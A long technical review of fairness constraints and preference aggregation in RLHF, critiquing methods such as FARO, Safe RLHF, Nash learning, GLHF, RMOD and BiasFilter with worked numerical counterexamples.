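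The definition of Y causes a problem here. In the 2026 paper, Y is 1 when the reward model's ranking matches the human choice, so the criterion compares average p across groups separately for pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly. Suppose the model ranks 90% of boys' pairs correctly and 50% of girls', with an average p of 0.8 when right and 0.3 when wrong for both groups. It satisfies the criterion exactly, although its average p is 0.75 for boys and 0.55 for girls. In an earlier draft, Choi and colleagues defined Y as the human label, as the original criterion does. But they list the preferred answer first in every pair, so Y is always 1 and the criterion becomes identical to their demographic parity criterion.

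**Counterfactual fairness**, as Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, defined it, asks whether a decision about one person would be the same had that person belonged to another group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant whose race or gender changes while everything else stays the same. In symbols, with Ŷ(a) for the decision had the person's group been a, and z for what is known about the person,

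Pr(Ŷ(a) = o | z, a) = Pr(Ŷ(a′) = o | z, a) for every outcome o

FARO uses the same name for something easier to check:

|E[p | S = i, U = k] − E[p | S = j, U = k]| ≤ μ, for every value k of U

This criterion compares the average rewards for ten-year-old girls and ten-year-old boys. Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness would require taking one girl's question, changing her gender and checking whether the rewards change. If girls and boys ask about different subjects, their average rewards can match even though changing a child's gender would change the rewards. The earlier draft's other name for the criterion, "conditional fairness", fits better.

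All three constraints concern how well the reward model predicts recorded preferences. They do not concern how the policy's answers describe people. If raters of every group prefer an answer that stereotypes women, and the reward model predicts all of them equally well, FARO finds no violation. Choi and colleagues say the method corrects biases in preference data without a specially curated fair dataset. By its own definitions, it can do so only where the bias shows up as unequal agreement between groups. (*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) uses the word differently again: it treats rewards as resources to allocate evenly, which its authors distinguish from social bias.)

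The effect of a parity constraint depends heavily on whether the reward model has access to the group label. In the 80/20 example, a model without the label can reach parity only by becoming indifferent between A and B. With the label, the model can give the two groups opposite reward gaps of 2.20. Its average p is then 0.82 for both groups, so parity requires no trade-off.

Parity can distort the reward model when one group's preferences are less predictable. Say 90% of one group's raters prefer A to B, while a second group of the same size splits 60/40 for A. A reward model that sees the group and matches both exactly has an average p of 0.82 for the first group and 0.52 for the second. To remove that gap at the lowest prediction loss, training must move the model's probability for A from 90% to 54% for the first group and from 60% to 68% for the second. The model then understates both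 the first group's near-consensus and the second group's division. Choi and colleagues saw no loss of calibration on US employment data, but this example shows that fairness can conflict with correctly representing the strength of preferences. They accept that exact equality is often infeasible and allow small gaps.

### How FARO trains the reward model

FARO adds the gaps between groups to the prediction loss, with a separate Lagrange multiplier for each constraint. The algorithm starts with every multiplier at zero and trains the reward model until the loss almost stops changing. It then measures the gaps and raises the multiplier on each violated constraint. If the tolerance is 0.05, the gap is 0.12 and the step size is 10, the multiplier rises by 0.7. A cap R stops any multiplier from growing without limit. Each new round trains the reward model again from a random start, so the method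 takes a lot of compute. After T rounds, the algorithm returns the average of the parameters from all the rounds.

Gradient training can't use a count of correct rankings, because a small change in the rewards usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives no direction for improvement. FARO therefore uses the probability p, which changes smoothly. The gap in p between groups can be smaller than the gap in actual rankings, although Choi and colleagues say it can't. If every reward difference is +0.1 in one group and −0.1 in the other, the model ranks every pair correctly for the first group and none for the second, but the gap in average p is only 0.05. A developer who cares about rankings needs to measure them separately.

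Another obstacle is the number of comparisons, since g groups form g(g − 1)/2 pairs. FARO picks one group as an anchor and compares each other group only with that one, which leaves g − 1 comparisons. Three genders and three kinds of employment make nine combined groups, so 36 comparisons become 8. Each comparison needs two constraints, one for each direction of the gap. Equalized odds doubles the number of constraints, and counterfactual fairness multiplies it by the number of values of U.

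Anchoring weakens the guarantee because two groups that are each within 0.05 of the anchor, one above and one below, can be 0.10 apart. A developer who wants every pair within 0.05 must keep each group within 0.025 of the anchor. FARO also allows tighter limits for groups the developer considers vulnerable. The number of constraints grows only linearly with the number of groups, but combining attributes quickly increases the number of groups. Five attributes with four values each produce 1,024 groups, many of them with hardly any data.

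### Testing the guarantees

For the reward model, Choi and colleagues state that the gaps exceed their tolerances by at most

ρ + Õ(R/√T) + O(√(log(1/δ)/n_min))

where ρ is the error left by each round of training, δ the probability that the guarantee fails, and n_min the size of the smallest group. The last term is large for small groups. With 100 comparisons and δ = 0.05 it is already 0.17, before any constant factor.

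The appendix proof relies on convexity to get from the separate rounds to their averaged parameters. For a convex function, the value at an average is no higher than the average of the values. But p is computed with the logistic function, which is convex on one side of zero and concave on the other, so convexity fails even for a linear reward. Averaging can do more damage with neural networks. In a tiny network whose reward is a × w × x, where x is the input, the parameters (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give identical rewards, but their average, (0, 0), gives every input a reward of zero. The proposition also covers all three criteria at once, although Choi and colleagues enforce one per run. Their earlier draft lets the developer return the round that does best on validation data instead of the average, which is more sensible, but the proof doesn't cover that choice.

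A separate result concerns the policy. Write Δ for its largest gap between groups. Choi and colleagues bound how far RLHF can worsen it:

Δ(trained policy) ≤ Δ(reference policy) + √(2 × KL)

A gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1. Once the KL divergence reaches 0.5, the bound's square-root drift term alone equals 1, so the bound rules nothing out. If the reference policy starts with a gap of 0.1, this happens at a KL of 0.41. KL adds up over the tokens of an answer, so an average of 0.005 per token reaches 0.5 in 100 tokens. In the 80/20 example with a uniform reference policy, the KL is 0.12 at β = 1, which gives a drift term of 0.49. At β = 0.1 the KL is 0.69, above the 0.5 limit. Choi and colleagues present the bound as protection against aggressive fine-tuning, but aggressive fine-tuning makes the KL large and the bound too loose to be useful. The bound also doesn't depend on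 the reward's fairness, so it would be the same for a biased reward.

As stated, the bound can fail even at small distances, because its KL is an average over all prompts. Suppose 10% of prompts come from one group, and the reference policy answers A half the time for everybody. If training makes the policy answer A almost always for that group and changes nothing else, the average KL is about 0.07. The formula allows a gap of 0.37, but the actual gap is nearly 0.5. Replacing the average with the largest KL in any one group fixes the proof, though the limit at a KL of 0.5 remains.

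The theorem that matters most for FARO says that a fairer reward gives a fairer policy:

Δ(policy from FARO's reward) ≤ Δ(policy from an ordinary reward) + ε

with the same reference policy and β on both sides, and ε for the slack in the reward's own guarantee. The proof starts from the closed-form solution, in which a larger reward gap between two answers produces larger odds in favour of the better one. That is correct for a single pair. It then infers that a smaller disparity between groups in the reward must produce a smaller disparity in the policy, which doesn't follow. A group disparity is a difference between averages over prompts, and the policy's probabilities depend on β and the reference policy as well as the reward. The earlier draft stated the theorem "under standard monotonicity assumptions". The 2026 version drops those words and treats monotonicity as proved.

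The consistent and divided groups above are counterexamples. FARO's reward has no disparity here, so ε is zero. The policy's disparity is the difference between the groups in how often it gives A, the answer most raters in both groups prefer.

| Setting | Ordinary reward: A's share for consistent / divided group | FARO reward: A's share for consistent / divided group |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1, uniform reference policy | 90% / 60% | 54% / 68% |
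| β = 0.1, uniform reference policy | above 99.9% / 98% | 86% / above 99.9% |
| β = 1, reference gives A 20% / 60% | 69% / 69% | 23% / 76% |

FARO narrows the gap in the top row from 30 points to 13, but at β = 0.1 it widens the gap from 2 points to 14. With the unequal reference policy, the ordinary reward happens to cancel the existing bias, while the fair reward increases it from 40 points to 53. If disparity is instead measured by how often the policy's answer matches the choice of a random rater from each group, the theorem holds in the first two rows. It still fails in the third, where the gap is 12 points with the ordinary reward and 27 with FARO's.

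Monotonicity does hold under narrow assumptions. With two possible answers, a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and exact optimisation, the policy gives each answer with its Bradley-Terry probability, so it agrees with each group's raters exactly as often as the reward model does. Monotonicity also holds in general for the policy's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), because at the exact optimum the differences in implicit reward between answers equal those in the reward model. But the implicit reward measures how training changed the policy, whereas users see the policy's answers. Outside these cases, the transfer from reward to policy is a hypothesis that needs testing.

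Choi and colleagues also prove that a frontier of best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness exists. This result is weak because it would hold even if every point on the frontier involved a heavy loss of accuracy.

### Constraining the policy directly

Fairness in the reward may not carry over to the policy, so a developer could constrain the policy instead. The most developed methods of this kind come from work on safety. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then trains the policy to maximise reward subject to a limit on its average cost. It does not guarantee that the finished policy stays within the limit.

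Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one. During training they constrain a deliberately pessimistic estimate, the mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, with a Lagrange multiplier to enforce it. The multiple is generous because a policy that has gone through many updates on the same prompts will look safer on them than it is. The finished policy then takes a test on m prompts kept out of training. With s for the standard deviation of the costs and t for a value from Student's t-distribution, the test computes

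upper bound = mean cost + t × s/√m

If the bound is no higher than the limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model. Suppose the limit is zero, m is 100, s is 2 and the permitted failure rate is 10%, so that t is 1.29. A mean cost of −0.3 gives a bound of −0.04 and passes. A mean cost of −0.2 gives a bound of +0.06 and fails, although the mean is within the limit.

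The probability that the algorithm returns an unsafe policy is guaranteed to be at most δ. Unlike FARO's certificate, this guarantee doesn't require convexity or convergence, because it comes from a test on fresh data. It does assume that the average cost is approximately normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. It also assumes that the cost model is correct, so a policy can pass the test despite causing a harm that the cost model misses. In 30 trials at δ = 0.1, Chittepu and colleagues found no unsafe policy; a procedure that failed 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of the same result.

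Training the policy and the multiplier together can also be unstable. The multiplier rises while the policy violates its limit, and it is still high when the policy complies. The policy then overshoots, the multiplier falls too far, and the cycle starts again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows this in an example with two possible answers. The policy is allowed to give the more rewarding answer at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already gives it 30% of the time, so the best policy is the one training started from, but ordinary updates circle around it without settling. Earlier theory often guarantees only that the average over all rounds is good, which is little help to a developer who deploys the policy from the last round.

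Their remedy, called an optimistic update, uses a prediction of the next step. In their implementation, the multiplier is adjusted according to twice the current violation minus the previous one. If the violation falls from 0.10 to 0.04, an ordinary update still raises the multiplier, but the optimistic value is 2 × 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.02, so the multiplier starts to fall. Li and colleagues prove that the last policy then approaches the optimum, with its distance shrinking by at least a constant factor each round. This proof treats the policy as a table of probabilities that can be set freely. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the errors in the updates.

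Similar methods exist for DPO. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) includes a version that adjusts the multiplier during training and scores the current policy with an existing cost model, since fresh human feedback is expensive. Choi and colleagues also apply FARO's constraints to DPO through the implicit reward. The constraints then apply during policy training, but they still measure agreement on recorded pairs.

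### From a safety limit to a gap between groups

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, add penalties for demographic parity and related criteria to PPO, but for groups of interacting agents rather than language models. Chittepu and colleagues note that their statistical framework covers fairness as well as safety. Much of the mathematics of safety constraints also applies to fairness. A difference between two groups' average scores is an average over prompts and answers with different weights, so it fits the form that Li and colleagues assume. FARO's average p would not fit, because it depends on the policy's probabilities through a logistic function.

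Their convergence proof also requires that some policy satisfy every constraint with a margin. For safety constraints, a model that refuses every dangerous request might qualify. No policy qualifies if the constraint is exact equality between groups, because the gap can't be strictly below zero in both directions, so the developer has to allow some positive gap.

Testing for a gap between groups on held-out prompts takes more data than testing an average. With 900 test prompts from one group and 100 from another, and a standard deviation of 2 in each, the standard error is 0.06 for the overall average but 0.21 for the gap, nearly all of it from the smaller group. Nine groups with an anchor need 16 one-sided tests, and running each at about 0.6% is a simple way to keep the total failure rate at 10%. The developer must also know which group each prompt belongs to. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete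 Demographics* points out that group criteria can't be applied directly when that information is incomplete, and chatbot users seldom supply it.

The larger change is that a fairness constraint can reward worse answers. A safety multiplier always pushes in a desirable direction because lower harm is an improvement for everyone, but a gap between groups also closes when the better-off group gets worse answers. Suppose the constraint limits the gap in average reward, and the better-off group sends a share s of the prompts. The multiplier λ then changes the training signal for that group from the reward r to r × (1 − λ/s). If the group sends half the prompts and λ rises above 0.5, the signal reverses, and training favours worse answers for those users. A minimum score for every group would avoid this, since it never penalizes a good answer.

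Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, work with a gap of this kind in language models. They use pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender of the person mentioned, and penalize half the squared difference between the average rewards, μ and μ′, of the answers to each:

½ (μ − μ′)²

The penalty has a fixed weight instead of a multiplier. Its gradient lowers the average reward on the higher-scoring prompt and raises it on the other, though training also includes the ordinary reward, which counteracts the decrease.

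The arbitrary constant that prevents MaxMin-RLHF from identifying the worst-off group is a problem here too. Demir and colleagues point out that rewards for different prompts have no common scale. If answers to a prompt about a woman receive an average reward of 3 and answers to the matching prompt about a man receive an average of 5, the gap may have nothing to do with the quality of the answers. FARO avoids this problem by using probabilities, in which the constant cancels.

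They solve this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. They take the answers about the man, use fixed rules to replace "he" with "she" and "male" with "female", and score them under the prompt about the woman, along with that prompt's original answers. If both sets now average 3, the gap of 2 came from the scale and the penalty is zero. They make the same comparison under the prompt about the man. This is closer than FARO's criterion to Kusner and colleagues' idea of changing one person's group and nothing else.

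It also requires someone to decide which prompts should get the same answer. Demir and colleagues worked with domain experts on a labelling policy that separates prompts where race or gender is irrelevant, prompts where a good answer depends on it, and prompts where either kind of answer is acceptable. They applied the penalty only to the first kind, and acknowledge that people can reasonably dispute how prompts are classified.

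## The case for maximising average welfare or serving groups separately

A utilitarian judges a policy by the average benefit it brings to its users. Max-min training can lower this average because it accepts any loss to the other groups in exchange for the smallest gain to the worst-off one. If a group is worst off because no available answer helps it much, training keeps favouring the users who have the least to gain.

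*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If society's preferences over uncertain outcomes obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Max-min breaks these axioms. If outcome A gives one group nothing and outcome B gives the other group nothing, max-min ranks A and B equally but ranks a coin toss between them higher, which no expected-utility maximiser would do. Egalitarians can reply that the coin toss is fairer because it gives both groups a chance. The theorem also leaves the weights open, so it doesn't prove that everyone should count equally.

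In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues argue for maximising average welfare because the data leave an unknown constant in each group's rewards. This constant can change the max-min policy, but not which answer has the highest average. In the 80/20 example, adding 3 to the majority's rewards raises every answer's average by 2.4, so the order stays the same. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards have this property. They choose equal weights, but accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

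The proof covers only rules that score an answer from the groups' rewards for that answer. Regret also depends on a group's rewards for other answers, so the proof does not apply to a max-min rule based on regret. Averaging also has a problem with comparing rewards between groups, because it assumes that a reward difference of 1 matters equally to every group.

Egalitarians also object that a high average can hide avoidable neglect. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to divide a limited budget for human labels when an AI model guesses the rest. A person's utility, U, is the accuracy of the labels that represent their preferences. They prove that maximising the average can leave a group far below its minimum even when the budget could meet every group's minimum. Their rule multiplies the value of a small improvement by (U + ε)^(ρ − 1). At ρ = 1 everybody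 counts equally, and as ρ falls the rule approaches max-min. With ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, one of the settings they test, an improvement for someone whose utility is 0.6 counts about four times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.9. This weighting avoids the utilitarian complaint about unlimited sacrifice, because a large enough loss to others can still outweigh the worst-off person's claim.

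### Why pooled RLHF does not maximise the average

Ordinary RLHF doesn't reliably maximise average welfare, because its Borda scores depend on which alternatives raters saw. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three answers, A, B and C, of which B has the highest average reward. DPO ranks B first when C makes up 2% of the alternatives, but ranks A above B when C makes up 4%, even with unlimited data. They also estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and found that changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top option for 9%.

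A choice also reveals only part of how much someone cares. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and assume

P(user picks x over y) = σ(c × [u(x) − u(y)])

where c measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect.

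Suppose c is 5, and 19% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 81% get 0.1 from B and nothing from A. The minority picks A 99% of the time, but the majority picks B only 62% of the time. B wins 50.5% of the pooled comparisons, so RLHF without a KL penalty always answers B. This gives an average utility of 0.08, while always answering A would give 0.19. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves the choices only four times as far from an even split, because the logistic curve flattens as the difference in utility grows.

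Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (c/2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

when there are many possible answers. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues adjust the sizes of two groups like those above until every comparison is an even split. The best answer then looks the same as all the others, however much data the developer collects.

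| How often people with the strongest possible preference choose accordingly | D, the best possible guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 3.46 | 11.97 |

More reliable raters make the guarantee worse, because hesitation is what reveals a weak preference.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves D exactly. It treats alignment as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the answer that users prefer, and returns an equilibrium strategy. No other policy within the same KL limit beats that strategy more than half the time on average. This includes the policy with the highest average welfare, W\*. Gölz and colleagues then bound the logistic curve by straight lines, which turns the result about choices into one about welfare:

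0 ≤ W/4 − ℓ × W\*, with ℓ = [σ(c) − 1/2]/c

Here W is the average welfare of the Nash policy, so W\*/W is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D. Nash learning would still answer B in the example, where average welfare falls by a factor of 2.3 and the limit is 2.5.

With a KL limit, RLHF can do much worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially in c. Gölz and colleagues construct an example in which raters nearly always compare A or B with a third answer, C, and rarely compare A with B. B earns a slightly higher reward than A because a tiny minority loves it, although A has far higher average utility. The reference policy almost never gives C, so the trained policy has to give A or B, and RLHF steers it to B.

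Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace this exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the reference policy gives. When the two match and the developer caps extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion grows only linearly in c, the same rate as the best possible guarantee. A developer who collects comparisons on the reference policy's own answers is close to this case, so the exponential loss is a risk for developers who reuse old or borrowed preference data.

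The average could be recovered from better data, with one rater of each type judging every pair. The odds that they all choose A rather than all choose B are the product of each type's odds, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of their reward gaps. Shirali and colleagues therefore train only on unanimous pairs. This discards most of the data in the 80/20 example, where raters from the two camps would agree only 18% of the time. They prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best average must discard the disagreements. The alternative is to fit a reward model to each group and average the scores. A utilitarian could use the reward models from MaxMin-RLHF and change only the final step.

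Egalitarians similarly have too little information when each rater supplies only one comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater and optimise any welfare rule.

Even a policy that maximises average welfare perfectly may be hard to accept. In the example with groups of 19% and 81%, the utilitarian policy always answers A because the minority's preference is so intense, which leaves four-fifths of users with nothing. Max-min would give both groups a welfare of 0.09, but to do so it would answer A only 9% of the time and mostly serve the majority, which has little at stake.

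### A guarantee for every group

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth extend the Nash guarantee from the whole population to every group the developer names beforehand. They consider one prompt with m possible answers. Every user belongs to at least one group, and the system has access to each user's memberships in training and in use. Each rater supplies one comparison and follows the choice rule above, with the same c for everyone. Each group's benchmark is its own best lottery, the fixed set of probabilities over answers that serves its members best within the KL limit.

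With high probability, their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), satisfies

W(k) ≥ W\*(k)/D − error(k), for every group k at once

where W(k) is the group's average welfare and W\*(k) its benchmark. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters in the group and grows only slowly with the number of groups. If a group's members share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, its distortion approaches 1. When membership says nothing about preferences, no algorithm can improve on D.

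The constants in the error term are large. With four answers, six groups, a KL limit of 0.5 and 95% confidence, the bound provides no guarantee for a group that has supplied fewer than about 2,200 comparisons. Small minorities would often have supplied fewer than that.

The main advance is in handling overlapping groups. If groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning separately on each. But a woman over sixty belongs to at least two groups and can receive only one policy. Training a policy for every combination of ten groups could require about a thousand policies, many with hardly any data. GLHF instead keeps one lottery per group and serves each user a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries. After each comparison, it shifts the lotteries of all the rater's groups towards answers that beat the current mixture, and gives more weight to lotteries that outperform that mixture.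 One comparison from the woman over sixty therefore improves the estimates for both women and older people.

GLHF limits every listed group's shortfall, whereas group-robust DPO limits only the largest group loss. An egalitarian can reply that the benchmark is too low. If the reference model has few good answers for speakers of a minority dialect, even the best lottery the KL limit allows them is poor, so they get a bad result even at a distortion of 1. Unlisted groups have no guarantee of their own.

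GLHF was tested on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person in training. Worst-group distortion averaged 1.08 for GLHF and 1.28 for Nash learning, while an untrained policy that served all four coffees equally often scored 1.12. Nash learning, which trains for the population as a whole, thus left the worst-served group further from its benchmark than no training did, though GLHF did only slightly better than no training.

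### Raters who misreport to gain influence

A rule that responds to the strength of preferences gives raters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a developer fits the two groups' rewards separately in the 80/20 example and averages them by group size. If raters are honest, the average gap is 1.32 in favour of A. If the minority chose B 9,999 times in 10,000, its reward gap would rise from 2.20 to 9.21 and the average would favour B. Under a max-min rule based on regret, with no KL penalty, the same exaggeration would cut A's share from 50% to 19%. In pooled RLHF, it would lower the pooled preference for A only from 74% to 72%. Pooling flattens strong preferences, which lowers welfare but also limits the effect of exaggeration.

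Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse this problem in a framework that also covers utilitarian and max-min goals. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the model chooses between two options at a time. The model's effect on everybody's welfare then reduces to a single vector, its impact:

ψ = average over questions of [feature difference × (chance of choosing the first option − 1/2)]

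If a model has impact ψ, a person n with feature weights θ(n) has welfare θ(n) · ψ, measured relative to a model that chooses at random. The achievable impacts form a convex set, and each goal is a rule for picking a point in it. The utilitarian rule picks the point farthest in the direction of the average preference.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can benefit from misreporting their preferences. One such rule counts only which option each person prefers on each question. Another, random dictatorship, draws a person at random and answers as that person would. Both ignore how strongly people prefer an option, and the worst-case distortion of random dictatorship has no upper limit. In the example with 19% and 81%, random dictatorship would give an average utility of 0.10, less than the 0.14 from tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four real datasets, on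 kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, where preferences were not structured as in this example.

They also prove that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof when raters choose with perfect consistency. This result concerns choices between two options, and a model that gives each option about as often as raters choose it. Under Borda count with three or more answers, a rater can still misreport to help a favourite, by ranking its main rival last.

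Harm-bounded alignment maximises average welfare while keeping every person's welfare above a floor. The solution is again a weighted average, with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below the floor. A floor of zero means that nobody does worse than under a random model. Raising the floor to the highest level that everyone can reach gives the max-min policy with the best average. Unlike plain max-min, this policy takes the better-off groups' welfare into account. Harm-bounded alignment still leaves an incentive to exaggerate, because the rule is utilitarian whenever nobody is at the floor.

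### Separate policies and shared standards

Personalisation avoids much of this conflict by giving different users different answers. Suppose two equally large groups each value their own favourite answer at 1 and the other group's at 0. Any lottery between the two answers that is applied to everyone yields an average of 0.5. A policy that can tell the groups apart and gives each its favourite yields 1, which both a utilitarian and an egalitarian would prefer. Fitting a separate model to every user would take too much data, so Halpern and colleagues describe methods that share most of the model and learn a few numbers per person. A system can also show several answers and let the user choose.

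These methods need to know something about the user. In the 80/20 example, always answering A matches users' choices 74% of the time. A system that guesses each user's group, with equal accuracy for both groups, does better on average only if it guesses correctly more than 80% of the time. At 75% accuracy, it matches 70% of choices overall, but the minority's match rate rises from 10% to 70%. An egalitarian could therefore favour personalisation where a utilitarian would reject it.

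Serving groups separately can stereotype people even when everyone's group is known perfectly. Suppose the 90% figure for the majority means that one member in ten firmly prefers B. A policy that serves the group's favourite then gives those members the wrong answer every time because of their group. If the label is gender or race, personalisation also conflicts with the fairness constraints of the previous section, which require some answers to be the same for everyone. Using a person's stated preferences instead of demographic labels reduces this problem, but it can still narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. Halpern and colleagues report calls to limit personalisation for that reason.

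Some decisions can't be personalised. A hospital that uses a model to allocate kidneys has to give one answer to patients who want different ones, so egalitarians can argue that separate policies leave the hardest conflicts unresolved.

Others argue that developers should apply some standards before aggregating preferences. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy for everyone may be better where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual tastes. On this view, a developer first excludes false or dangerous answers, then chooses among the rest by averaging preferences, protecting the worst-off or personalising. Aggregation alone may not preserve even a standard that everyone shares. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with a restricted form can give the lower score to the answer that every rater prefers.

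An egalitarian can accept such a floor and add a minimum level of welfare for each group, but it is hard to decide who should set that minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing weights and floors concentrates power in whoever chooses them, though selecting raters for pooled RLHF already involves a similar choice. Written principles don't avoid the problem, because people who disagree about answers may also disagree about the principles, and someone still has to combine their views.

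## The case for correcting answers after training

The methods described so far build a fairness rule into the model during training. A developer who later changes the rule has to retrain the model, and a company that rents a model through an API, which takes prompts and returns text, usually can't change the model's weights. Answer-time methods change the output while the model generates it, without changing the weights.

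Supporters of correcting answers after training give mostly practical reasons. Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, notes that RLHF on a seven-billion-parameter model typically occupies several graphics processors for days, and that training for harmlessness can make a model refuse innocent requests. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, argue that safety requirements, regulations and uses keep shifting, and that each change to an objective the model was trained on requires another round of fine-tuning. A rule applied at answer time is separate from the model, so its operator can edit it or switch it off.

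### Protecting the weakest objective

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies the max-min idea while the model is writing. Its method, robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), protects qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than groups of people. With one reward model per group, the same procedure would be a version of MaxMin-RLHF that works while the model answers instead of during training.

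RMOD needs a value function V(g) for each objective g. This is a small model that reads an unfinished answer and predicts the reward it will earn if the unmodified model completes it. The language model then proposes 16 candidate continuations, each 16 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the value functions score them all. Next, the algorithm looks for the weights w(g), summing to one, that minimise

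log of the average over candidates of exp(λ × Σ w(g) V(g))

These weights are larger for objectives with low predicted values. As λ increases, the weights go from almost equal to nearly all on the weakest objective. The algorithm appends the candidate with the highest weighted total, then repeats this for the next 16 tokens.

RMOD's last step departs from the theory. Suppose three candidates have predicted helpfulness and harmlessness of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). By symmetry each objective gets a weight of one half, so the weighted totals are 1.5, 1.5 and 1, and the algorithm picks one of the first two candidates even though the third has the best minimum. In the theory, favoring the first two does no harm, because the ideal policy chooses between them at random and does well on both objectives on average. The implementation commits to one candidate and relies on later passages to restore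 the balance. RMOD also has the same problem as MaxMin-RLHF with arbitrary constants in the rewards. In one experiment, Son and colleagues put the rewards on a common scale, which sets the constants by convention.

The test of RMOD used Gemma 2 with two billion parameters and 1,024 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4o scored each answer on both qualities, and an answer won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower score of the unmodified model's answer. RMOD won 59.1% of the time, the same procedure with equal weights 57.6%, reinforcement learning on both rewards 54.6%, and DPO 52.8%. RMOD's lead over the trained models is clear, but its 1.5-point lead over equal weights is no larger than the sampling error of either figure. Picking the most helpful of 16 complete answers, ignoring harmlessness, won 58.5%. Most of the gain in this test therefore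 seems to come from having many candidates, and little from the max-min rule.

The rule looks better on the reward models that RMOD was built to score well on. There, the weaker objective reached 1.27, compared with 1.12 under equal weights. On a broader set of prompts with five objectives, RMOD raised safety, the weakest, while equal weights favored the other four at its expense. RMOD still did better than equal weights with up to ten objectives, such as autonomy and compassion, but both did worse as the number of objectives grew.

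### Discarding biased drafts

*BiasFilter* (2025) targets social bias directly. To build its fairness score, Cheng, Chen and colleagues collected five models' answers to 6,000 prompts that mention age, gender, race or religion. GPT-4 rated the bias in each answer, and the most and least biased answers to each prompt formed a pair. After dropping pairs with similar ratings and checking the rest by hand, they used the remaining 4,200 or so pairs to train an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO. The fairness score of a text is that model's implicit reward, which reflects how much training raised the text's probability.

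At answer time, BiasFilter has the language model write up to eight candidate passages of 128 tokens. It scores them, keeps the best four, has the model extend those, and repeats this until the answer is complete. It then returns the highest-scoring candidate. BiasFilter sets no minimum score, so if all eight candidates are biased, it returns the least biased one.

The printed scoring formula divides each token's contribution by its position in the answer. If the formula is applied literally, the first 128 tokens of a 512-token answer have about 19 times the weight of the last 128, so a stereotype near the end would barely affect the choice between answers that began differently.

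Cheng and colleagues used two benchmarks. On CEB, GPT-4 rates bias from 0 to 99 in text about four kinds of social group. FairMT measures the percentage of multi-turn conversations in which the model ends up agreeing with a biased opinion. The figures below are averages over the four kinds of group in CEB's text-continuation task and over FairMT's six types of conversation. The middle column shows a baseline that Cheng and colleagues trained with PPO to reduce bias.

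| Model | Unmodified: CEB / FairMT | Trained with PPO: CEB / FairMT | BiasFilter: CEB / FairMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16.5 / 66% | 15.0 / 54% | 10.5 / 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.3 / 74% | 19.9 / 59% | 16.8 / 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 20.0 / 93% | 17.6 / 81% | 15.9 / 74% |
| GPT-4o | 13.2 / 64% | not possible | 10.4 / 47% |

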